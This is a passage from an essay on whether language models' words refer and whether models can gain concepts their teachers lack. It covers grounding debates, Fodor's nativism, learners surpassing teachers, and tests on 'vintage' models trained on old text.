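Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection in a model's training. On their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain fire when an edge is in front of the eyes, so their firing carries information about edges. Evolution kept these cells because they carried that information, so their function is to detect edges, and firing when no edge is present is an error. Smoke also carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so, so smoke without fire is not an error.

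A text-only model can carry information about saffron, as it does about colour, through what people chose to write. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know only from reading and hearsay. It is less clear that training selects for carrying this information, because predicting the next word is a task within language, and a model succeeds whenever its word matches the writer's, whether or not the writer was right.

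Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people reward answers for being true. If people reward "bitter" and penalise "sweet" as descriptions of saffron, an internal state that survives because it helped produce the true answer has acquired the function of tracking how saffron tastes. A later answer of "sweet" would be an error in the same sense as a cell's false alarm. In a post about the paper, they suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board because doing so improves its predictions.

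Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the selection also comes secondhand from people. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so flies have shaped the frog's detector. A model's answers only have to satisfy a person. If that person has never tasted saffron and checks a cookbook, the model is rewarded for agreeing with the cookbook. For Cojocariu, the frog is in contact with its world before any language is involved, and a system that learned only from language never has such contact.

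His objection is strong against training that relies on human judgement, though a judge who does know saffron would pass on some of the correction she has had from the world. It has less force where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When a program runs a model's code and rewards the model if the result is correct, the reward depends on what an actual computer does. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots trained on images, language and movement together, so that at least some internal states survive because they help the robot to act successfully. None of this helps a text-only model with saffron, since no automatic test of its sentences involves tasting anything.

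In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that a pure language model such as GPT-3 cannot understand human languages, because it performs only linguistic tasks and so does not represent the objects that words describe. A chatbot may have tasks that concern the world outside language, such as helping someone order spices. Butlin thinks that once it represents things outside language, it can acquire concepts from its human community as Putnam acquired "elm", even if it never perceives what they apply to. Many systems in use today are closer to his chatbots than to GPT-3, because developers train them to carry out tasks as well as to continue text.

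Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is good for if it does not bring understanding. Part of the answer is that grounding explains how a model can be wrong about saffron, rather than merely produce an unusual string of words. Being wrong about saffron is a smaller achievement than understanding it, but according to the octopus argument, a model trained only on text cannot do even that.

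### A thinker with no senses

Many objections to language models rest on the assumption that thought requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that it does not. He asks whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something similar, a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and nothing to touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if his eyes were uncovered.

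Chalmers argues that we seem able to conceive of a being that has never sensed anything but judges that one and one make two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. He looks for a defeater in theories that tie thought to perception, the body or the environment. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on such things but implausible that all do. The concept "red" may be partly made of visual experience, for example, but it is hard to see what experience the concept "two" would be made of.

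The weakest step in the argument is from what we can conceive to what is possible. People could once conceive of water that was not H2O, and Chalmers admits that thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing. He also thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. So his argument is about what is possible in principle, and gives little evidence about whether predicting text would produce a thinker.

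A pure thinker could have concepts of number, logic, cause, truth and itself. Chalmers says it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" and "loud", or bodily actions such as walking, dancing and singing. It could understand space as mathematicians describe it, but perhaps not as people perceive it. It could not think of a perceived object as "that one", and arguably could not have the concept of water or Barack Obama, since it has no connection with either.

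A language model receives and produces text, so Chalmers compares it with a pure thinker that can also use language. Language gives this thinker much of what it lacked. After reading enough sentences about Obama, it can think about him, because the name connects it with him through other people who use it. The same should be true of saffron. But the thinker could have only a partial concept of "bitter", like the one Mary had of red in her black-and-white room. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses would limit what a language model could think but wouldn't rule out thought. He doesn't claim that language models actually think.

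His treatment of "saffron" thus depends on borrowed reference, which the arithmetical examples don't support. Someone could accept that a pure thinker could prove theorems and still agree with Harnad that concepts of physical things have to start with perception.

### Relying on other people's contact with the world

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults what people have written and interprets it. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. The human route also includes experience of the world, which has no equivalent on the model's route.

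For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims that the person takes from the model's answer. The right side is the set that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable writing. "Saffron tastes bitter" is in both sets, so it is sound. "Saffron cures baldness" is presumably only in the first, so it is a hallucination, the usual word for a model's unsupported statements. Soundness depends on what reliable writing supports, which may differ from what is true. If reliable writers had got the taste wrong, a model that repeated their mistake would be sound but wrong. A lucky guess that nobody could have drawn from their writing would be a hallucination even if it was true.

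The framework treats the model's output as a string that a person has to interpret, so the formula doesn't prove that models lack meaning. That conclusion rests instead on the observation that people did all the looking and tasting. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree with that observation, as would Coelho Mollo and Millière, but they differ from Floridi and colleagues over whether a connection between words and the world that a model inherits from people counts as the model's own.

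The uranium example suggests that it can be, because otherwise most people's thoughts about uranium would not be about uranium. But people who have never been near uranium have handled other metals, and what they read about uranium builds on that experience. A text-only model has no first-hand contact with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case. The dependence may matter less for reference than for understanding. Luke manages to refer with a single false sentence, while understanding seems to need more than one secondhand connection.

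### Verdicts on one sentence

The table applies these writers' accounts to a text-only model that produces "saffron tastes bitter", though none of them discusses saffron. It leaves out acquaintance because none of the accounts implies that such a model knows what the bitterness tastes like.

| Account | Does "saffron" refer to saffron? | Does the model understand the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Only through its readers | No |
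| Harnad | Not until perception grounds a base vocabulary | Left aside |
| Bender and Koller | No | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Inferences alone do not settle it | Yes, as far as its web of inferences is right |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to a speech community | Left aside |
| *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* | No, because the model lacks the right intentions | No |
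| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if training selected states for tracking the facts | Left aside |
| Cojocariu | No | No, though it may master the language |
| Butlin | No, though a chatbot's word might | No, though a chatbot might |
| Chalmers | Yes, if the model can think | In part, because its concept of bitterness is incomplete |
| Floridi and colleagues | Only through people's contact with saffron | No |

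Several of the accounts that allow reference are not about understanding, so they conflict with Searle less than they appear to. A model's word "saffron" could refer to the spice, in Mandelkern and Linzen's sense, even if Searle was right that nothing in the machine understood the word.

The model has part of the concept of saffron, since it can draw inferences about saffron and sort descriptions of spices, but it cannot sort the spices themselves. The chemist who cannot taste has more of the concept, because he can identify saffron by testing a sample in his laboratory.

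### Words for what nobody has named

The accounts also differ about whether a model could refer to something that no person has ever talked about. A model trained on thousands of kitchen notes might group together jars of saffron that cooks had complained about in slightly different ways, and invent a name for the fault the jars share. No chain of speakers connects the new name to the fault, so if a model can only borrow reference, the name has to get it from the old words that describe the jars.

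"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, discusses cases in which a language model uses a new name for a new thing. Even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it, as a photocopy does, but a new name for a new thing is harder to explain this way. It would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald think this explanation is open to philosophers who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

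On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model would not need a name for the fault in the saffron. If training preserved an internal state because it tracked that fault, the state would be about the fault, even if no person had noticed it. They take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly alien, because training may reward a model for tracking features of the world that people do not pick out.

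## How a learner can gain a concept its teachers lack

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no one can learn a new basic concept, from teachers or in any other way. If he was right, a model could not learn to recognise a fault in saffron that no cook had noticed unless it could already represent that fault in some form.

### Fodor's argument

Imagine an experiment in which you see coloured shapes one at a time, and someone tells you which are "daxes". You guess that a dax is anything red. Then a small blue circle turns out to be a dax, and after a few more tries you settle on "small or red". You could test that guess only because you already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or" and could combine them. You learned which combination the word stood for.

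Fodor believed that people can learn a concept only by forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to. This method can't work for basic concepts, which are not built from others. The correct hypothesis about "red" is that it applies to red things, and nobody could form that hypothesis without already having the concept. So Fodor concluded that basic concepts are innate.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces how Fodor later extended this conclusion. He came to think that almost every concept with a word of its own is basic, and therefore innate, even "carburettor". By 2008 he also denied that people learn complex concepts. He accepted that a blow to the head might give someone a new concept, but he did not count this as learning, because the blow would not be evidence for anything.

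Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also seems to apply to neural networks. A network's design determines in advance every setting its connections could have, and training only selects one of them.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) replies that much learning involves no hypotheses. For example, an animal that feels sick after eating an unfamiliar food avoids it from then on, without weighing rival explanations. She also objects to saying that people possess every concept they could ever come to use, because this credits everyone with "quark" at birth without explaining how anyone becomes able to think about quarks.

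Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor assumed that someone who tests a hypothesis must already have been able to think it. But a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck without having the ability to hit bullseyes, and a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random could arrive at a new one in the same way. This seems to explain new complex concepts better than new basic ones, since a random combination still needs parts to combine.

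Rule and Piantadosi accept that, in theory, learning may not add to what people can express, because a few simple operations are enough to express anything a computer can calculate. In practice, people have limited memory and time, so learning a useful combination of those operations can make new thoughts possible. Similarly, a programming library doesn't increase what the language can express, but it may let a programmer finish in an afternoon something that would otherwise take years.

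The replies weaken Fodor's argument, but even if it succeeded, it would not confine pupils to the concepts their teachers use. On Fodor's view, both Kepler and his teacher Maestlin were born with the concept of an orbit, but only Kepler came to use it. A machine's design also gives it a range of possible concepts, and we have no reason to assume that its range is the same as ours.

### From number words to numbers

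Carey argues that people learn new basic concepts through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example, which she summarises in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), is how children learn to count.

A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" the way she might recite "a, b, c, d", without knowing that the words are about quantity. Over about the next year and a half, she learns what the first few words mean, one at a time, by matching each to a remembered set of that size. Then she notices that these are also the first words of her list. Each of these words means one more than the word before it, and she guesses that this holds for the rest of the list. Now she can work out what "seven" means, a number she previously had no way to express. The memorised list acted as a placeholder, a set of symbols whose relations to one another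 she knew before she knew what they meant.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield object in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006) that this guess is not enough. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine" and have worked out that each new word means one more than the word before. Fran then learns the usual words for larger numbers. Jan is taught to start again after "nine", so she says "none" for ten biscuits and "one" for eleven. Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran does, but her system has only ten numbers, which repeat like the hours on a clock. The twins can work out from the rule what the next word means, but not which word comes next. Fran ends up with the natural numbers only because she also learned a list with the right structure.

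One reply is that children begin with some sense of number that would rule out Jan's system. Even if they don't, the objection seems to show only that the guess isn't enough by itself. To understand "seven", a child needs both the list, which supplies the structure, and the small sets, which supply the link to quantity.

Bootstrapping in childhood also isn't enough for a pupil to overtake her teachers, because the adults who taught her the counting list already understood it. In *The Prehistory of Number Concept*, Overmann, Wynn and Coolidge ask how anyone could have grasped number before such a list existed. They suggest that objects such as strings of beads once served the same purpose.

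Scientists have to make their own placeholders. Kepler suspected that the Sun somehow moved the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever it emitted that moved them. At first the term meant little more than that. According to Carey, Kepler filled in the details over several years through analogies with light and magnetism, and the result was an ancestor of Newton's gravity. Unlike Newton's gravity, which bends the planets' paths, the *vis motrix* was supposed to keep them moving.

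### Pupils who went beyond their teachers

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. An expanded school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, and a vocational school followed in 1981. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. But the pupils began to communicate with one another through gestures, which each new group of children learned and developed further.

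Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, filmed 30 deaf signers and 10 hearing Spanish speakers retelling a cartoon. They studied descriptions of movements such as rolling down a hill, which has a manner (rolling) and a path (down). When the hearing speakers showed both in gesture, they always used a single hand movement. Signers who had joined the community before 1984 gave manner and path separate signs, one after the other, in 27% of the descriptions that included both. The figure was 78% for those who joined in the next ten years and 73% for those who joined later. Some signers in every group also used patterns such as "roll descend roll" to show that two things happened at once.

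The second group had gone beyond the first, whose members were by then adolescents and never fully adopted the change. The concepts were not new to Nicaragua, since Spanish has separate words for rolling and going down, but the children could not hear Spanish, and hearing people's gestures did not separate the two. Senghas and colleagues attribute the new grammar to the way children learn, by breaking wholes into parts and putting the parts in order. If they are right, the children surpassed the people they learned from because of their own way of learning. A machine learns differently, so it might depart from its teachers in a less familiar direction.

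An American boy known as Simon learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents, who had learned it late and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. Singleton and Newport found in *When learners surpass their models* (2004) that his signing was much more regular than theirs. On most of the grammar they tested, he did as well as children who had learned from native signers. Mandelshtam and Komarova used a mathematical model to show that a learner can come to use a language more consistently than its teachers without any built-in expectations about which patterns the language will have.

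Simon's parents used the correct forms often enough that he could improve on their signing by settling on the most common form wherever they were inconsistent. But when Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults an artificial language in which one piece of grammar appeared unpredictably, the adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency.

Concepts can change in a scientific revolution. Thomas Kuhn gives the example of "planet" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Before Copernicus, astronomers used the word for bodies that wander among the fixed stars, which included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Copernicus's followers added the Earth, removed the Sun, and reclassified the Moon as a satellite. Kuhn argued that, besides correcting a mistake about the Sun, they changed the meaning of "planet" so that it would still mark a useful distinction in the heavens as they now saw them.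 He thought such changes follow a crisis, in which problems that the old theory ought to solve keep coming back. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition, for example, would correct an error in one place only to find another elsewhere.

Any astronomer in 1540 could have understood the new definition of a planet as "a body that circles the Sun". He might still have thought the category useless, because he believed that the Sun circled the Earth. Teachers may likewise understand a pupil's new concept but reject it because it conflicts with their other beliefs. Kuhn made the stronger claim that rival theories cannot be fully translated into each other.

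### Averaging out the teachers' errors

A machine can do what Simon did on a much larger scale. Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A pupil who always goes with the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a pupil who goes with the majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the teachers. With eleven such teachers, the figure rises to about 92%. If the teachers all learned from the same faulty book and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If three independent teachers are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less often than any one of them, about 35% of the time.

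Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea in chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from an online chess site and did not tell them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. A setting called temperature determined how the program turned each model's probabilities into moves. In the usual method, the chance of choosing option y is

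P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ P(y′)^(1/τ)

Here P(y) is the probability the model gives to option y, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses each option with the probability the model gives it. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes their chances to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperatures near 0, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

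Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. It performs as if it picked a teacher at random for each move, so its result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it plays the move its teachers collectively favour, as if by vote.

The experiment's results matched the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from playing much better in a few positions, probably because the models avoided blunders that individual players made at critical moments.

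The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, so there is less error for a vote to cancel. They did find less variety, but they could measure it only in positions that came up often, mainly in openings and endings, so their explanation is plausible but not proven.

A learner can play better than its teachers without having a new concept. A vote can choose a good move only if the teachers already favoured it, and Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. At most, averaging might give a learner a sharper version of a concept that its teachers applied unevenly, as Simon had a more regular grammar than his parents. Averaging alone does not produce even the mildest grade of foreignness, a concept that is new but can be stated.

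### Combining what different teachers knew

Teachers may also know different things. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass all its teachers if each is expert in one area and chooses at random elsewhere. For example, one chess player might be good at openings and another at endings, and the model would learn both. But outside their field, people often make the same mistakes as everyone else rather than choosing at random, and a vote will not cancel shared mistakes.

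A learner who pools knowledge in this way knows more than any one teacher, but each of its concepts came from someone. It gains a new concept when it combines existing ones that nobody had put together. Rule and Piantadosi describe a model of word learning in which the learner starts with concepts such as "cause", "go" and "up", and can combine them to build "lift", which means to cause something to go up. Fodor's original argument allows new combinations of this kind.

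People have made discoveries by combining published knowledge. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers turn cold and white. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson put these findings together and proposed fish oil as a treatment, although he had found no paper that made the connection. This was a new belief rather than a new concept, but it shows that a literature can contain the parts of an idea that none of its authors had.

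Concepts built in this way can in principle be defined by listing their parts, but the list may be too long to be practical. If a concept combines two others, each of those combines two more, and so on through ten layers, the full definition contains 1,024 basic terms. Nobody could take that in at once, but a patient pupil might learn it one layer at a time, much as students learn mathematics.

The main obstacle is that pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, and no one has written about a combination of ideas that is new to everyone. The model may have all the parts, but nothing may lead it to combine them. A user's question or a later reward might do so. Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't settle whether a model can combine ideas in this way, because it assumes that the model will later meet situations like those it trained on.

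### Finding what many cases have in common

Suppose a learner reads thousands of records of objects' weights, volumes and whether they floated in water. A 20-kilogram log with a volume of 25 litres floated, and a 20-kilogram stone with a volume of 10 litres sank. A 6-kilogram box of 8 litres floated, while one of the same weight and 4 litres sank. Weight divided by volume predicts the results, though neither does alone. The objects that floated weighed 0.8 and 0.75 kilograms per litre, and those that sank weighed 2 and 1.5.

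A network could memorise the records, but it would do better on new objects if it calculated this ratio. It would then have an internal variable for density, even if no writer had used the word. Carey describes schoolchildren who do not yet distinguish weight from density and so cannot state a general rule about what floats. If the records had come from people like that, the network would have a concept that its teachers lacked.

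If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* applies similar reasoning to a hospital report that stops just before a blood test result. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down the result, but a model has to predict it from the patient's symptoms. Training therefore favours the parts of the network that track what is happening in patients. With enough reports, the network might come to track a disorder whose signs doctors regularly record but have never recognised as one condition.

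Such a variable could have any of the three grades of foreignness. Density is stateable, as weight for a given volume. The unrecognised disorder might be teachable, if doctors could learn to spot it by studying cases the model had grouped together. But a variable might depend on thousands of weak signs that no person could keep track of. The concept would then be unlearnable, though people could still use the model's answers.

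We don't know how often training produces a single variable. A collection of rough rules may predict nearly as well, as circles upon circles did for the planets, and If Anyone Builds It concedes that models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The records must also contain the relevant facts. If nobody had written down volumes, training could not have found density in them. And a network that used the ratio only to predict floating, without connecting it to anything else, would have at most a small part of the concept. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, offer one way to test whether this route works for ideas that people discovered later.

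### Reward for results

The last route does not require a model to match anything people have done. AlphaGo is a good example because DeepMind began by training a network to predict the moves of strong human players. The program then played against itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from any position. In a match, AlphaGo looked ahead from the current position, using the first network to suggest moves and the second to help judge the resulting positions.

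On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of his, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players usually make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it tends to give the opponent too much territory. Some expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but the stone turned out to be well placed for the fighting that followed, and AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

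The chess models only applied human skills more consistently, but that does not explain AlphaGo's move 37. A vote among human players would have chosen their most common move, and almost none of them would have played this one. AlphaGo chose it because its search and its estimates of who would win favoured it. In 2017 DeepMind also answered sceptics who might explain AlphaGo's whole victory as more consistent human skill. Its program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players within three days without seeing any human games, according to If Anyone Builds It.

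One surprising move does not show that AlphaGo had a new concept, because a program that looks far enough ahead can find a good move in one position without recognising what kind of position it is. To have a concept, AlphaGo would have to pick out other positions where a similar move works and draw conclusions about them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that AlphaGo had found such a pattern, but nobody knows whether people could learn it. AlphaZero provides better evidence, because researchers extracted chess concepts from it and taught them to people.

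Because the reward doesn't depend on whether people could understand the solution, this route could in principle lead to concepts of any grade. But it needs a test that a machine can apply very often at little expense. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games. Few questions in medicine or politics have a test like that. When people judge the answers instead, they may reject a good idea because they don't recognise it. Even with a perfect test, there is nothing to reinforce if the program never succeeds by chance. Human examples help it reach a first success, but they may also keep it close to what people already do.

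Mathematics is better suited to this approach because a program can check a formal proof. *If Anyone Builds It* reports signs since early 2025 that AI systems can do new mathematical work, but acknowledges that they may be applying human techniques faster or more persistently. Since a new proof can be built entirely from existing concepts, researchers who wanted to show that a system had gained a new one would have to find something in its proofs that mathematicians had no concept of before, and that also helped with other problems.

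## Tests on models cut off from later knowledge

Researchers can pick a concept that entered science at a known date, train a model only on text from before that date, and see whether the model arrives at it. The model's teachers are the people who wrote that text, and they lacked the concept. Because the researchers already have it, they can more easily tell whether the model has reached it.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

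Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911, to see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. In Newton's theory, a force pulls the Earth towards the Sun. In general relativity, the Sun curves space and time, and the Earth follows the straightest path available.

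A modern model can't take this "Einstein test", because its training data includes many accounts of the answer. Telling it to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't remove what it has learned about which puzzles of that time turned out to matter. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, call this problem lookahead bias, in which a model's apparent foresight may come from memorising later texts.

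The cutoff date also determines which ideas a model has to discover itself. Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and by 1911 he had predicted that gravity bends light. Training data that included everything published through 1911 would contain both ideas, but the model would still have to discover that gravity is curvature and find the equations. Testing whether a model can reach the earlier idea requires a cutoff before 1907.

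### What the vintage models can do

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. When they released it in April 2026, it was the largest vintage model they knew of.

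In an early attempt to study how well the model anticipates the future, they gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured its surprise in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one character. A score of 1 means that the model gave each character about an even chance on average, and higher scores mean more surprise. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used a similar measure to check whether vintage models lack knowledge from after their cutoffs, and also found a rise, while a modern model's surprise stayed flat. The rise shows that most later knowledge is missing. It is weak evidence about whether the model could foresee anything, because a description of a later event may score higher just because it uses new names.

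Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language invented about sixty years after their cutoff. Each model got a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

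Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be too generous, since a model that makes small random changes to an example could find the right one by chance in 100 attempts. Even a clear success would show only that the model could learn a concept from examples, which is easier than inventing it. The vintage models improved slowly with size but remained far behind models trained on the web.

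Keeping out later knowledge has proved difficult. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through a wrongly dated document or a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues' model has a 1913 cutoff, but it had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced these two leaks to periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume.

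Modern knowledge can also enter during later training. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers. Under this training, the earlier version of talkie began to answer in lists, like a web article. In an Einstein test, a modern judge could do more harm by favouring speculations about gravity that resemble modern physics. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training their model only on answers built from the words of old documents.

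A bigger problem at present is that vintage models have not learned much of what their teachers knew. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events before their cutoffs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some information not in the question. The conversational version of talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of events, and the best version of Luo and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model did so for 6.2%.

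Some of this weakness comes from the training text. Software transcribes the scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes with old print. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Both teams also used mainly English sources, while much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein relied on was in German.

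Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for one at the level of the original ChatGPT. No vintage model larger than talkie seems to have appeared by early October. Even the planned models would be weak candidates for the Einstein test, since nobody expected GPT-3 to produce new physics from modern text.

### Near misses from a model of 1900

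Michael Hla made a more direct attempt in his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900 and showed it the results of the key experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers came close to those theories. It described light as made up of definite quantities of energy, roughly Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, and suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Hla thought the model was too small for real reasoning and claimed only that it showed glimpses of intuition.

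That seems right, and there are other reasons for caution. Someone who chooses the experiments knowing which ones mattered has done part of the work. Readers who know the answer may also read it into a vague sentence. Luo and colleagues add that Hla's model learned to answer questions from responses that a modern model had written freely, which could have introduced modern ideas.

A concept also has to support inferences. Einstein inferred from the equivalence of gravity and acceleration that gravity slows clocks and bends light. If the model drew one of those conclusions without a hint, that would be much better evidence that it had the concept than a suggestive sentence would be.

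### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that current language models could not invent general relativity even with all the knowledge available to Einstein. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, the company Hassabis runs, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. If you know that burst pipes flood kitchens and that your pipe has burst, you can deduce that your kitchen is wet. If you have seen many burst pipes and many wet kitchens, you can infer the general rule by induction. If you come home to a wet kitchen and guess that a pipe has burst, you are using abduction, which means inferring something that would explain what you found.

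Zahavy first argues that induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the observations so well that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost none to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why heavy and light things fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

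One reply is that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory, which a machine could also do. Zahavy answers that the simplicity became apparent only at the end. Einstein first had to take up an unfamiliar geometry and work through equations more complicated than Newton's. A machine that always preferred the simpler option would probably have kept Newton's theory and explained Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, Vulcan.

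Deduction can't supply the theory either, because it draws conclusions from axioms and Einstein needed new axioms. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but discarded them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

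That leaves abduction, the jump to a new axiom. Einstein realized that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he called this the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When she lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them all at the same time, so they seem to fall together, just as they would on Earth. Zahavy holds that Einstein reached his axiom by simulating what this would feel like, and he calls language models structurally incapable of the jump because they have no sensations to simulate.

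### Whether the jump needs a body

The point about scarce evidence is persuasive against a system that only fits measurements, but a library of 1911 also contains physicists' arguments about their theories. According to Zahavy, Einstein's search began with a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory of gravity, bodies act on each other across empty space, while in the theory of electromagnetism a field carries the influence from place to place. Zahavy accepts that a machine could find such conflicts by searching the literature.

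The step from abduction to bodily experience is weaker. Everyone who has fallen has had the sensation, but only Einstein drew the conclusion. The fact he was explaining, that all bodies fall alike, had been in print since Galileo. Einstein treated it as a law about gravity instead of a coincidence, and it is hard to see why words could not convey that. People born blind reason well about the colours of imaginary objects. Zahavy could reply that the feeling of falling helped Einstein choose among many possible axioms, but that would make the jump harder without a body, not impossible.

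*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that scientific abduction doesn't always require continuous contact with the physical world, though it doesn't claim that current models have general scientific creativity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes an exception proposed by Farmer, in which someone recognises that two separately developed structures are equivalent. All the material for such a discovery could be on paper.

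*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* also reports that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. So Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man was not the only way to reach them. But Feynman already knew the result he was working toward, and a vintage model could not have followed his route because quantum field theory did not exist in 1911.

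*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a smaller part of the jump. Fourteen models answered abstract problems that have a usual answer, then similar problems with added constraints that made that answer wrong. Three of the models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 calls without the constraints, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 calls with them. So models can abandon a habitual answer when they are given a stated reason to. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could supply that reason itself, as Einstein had to.

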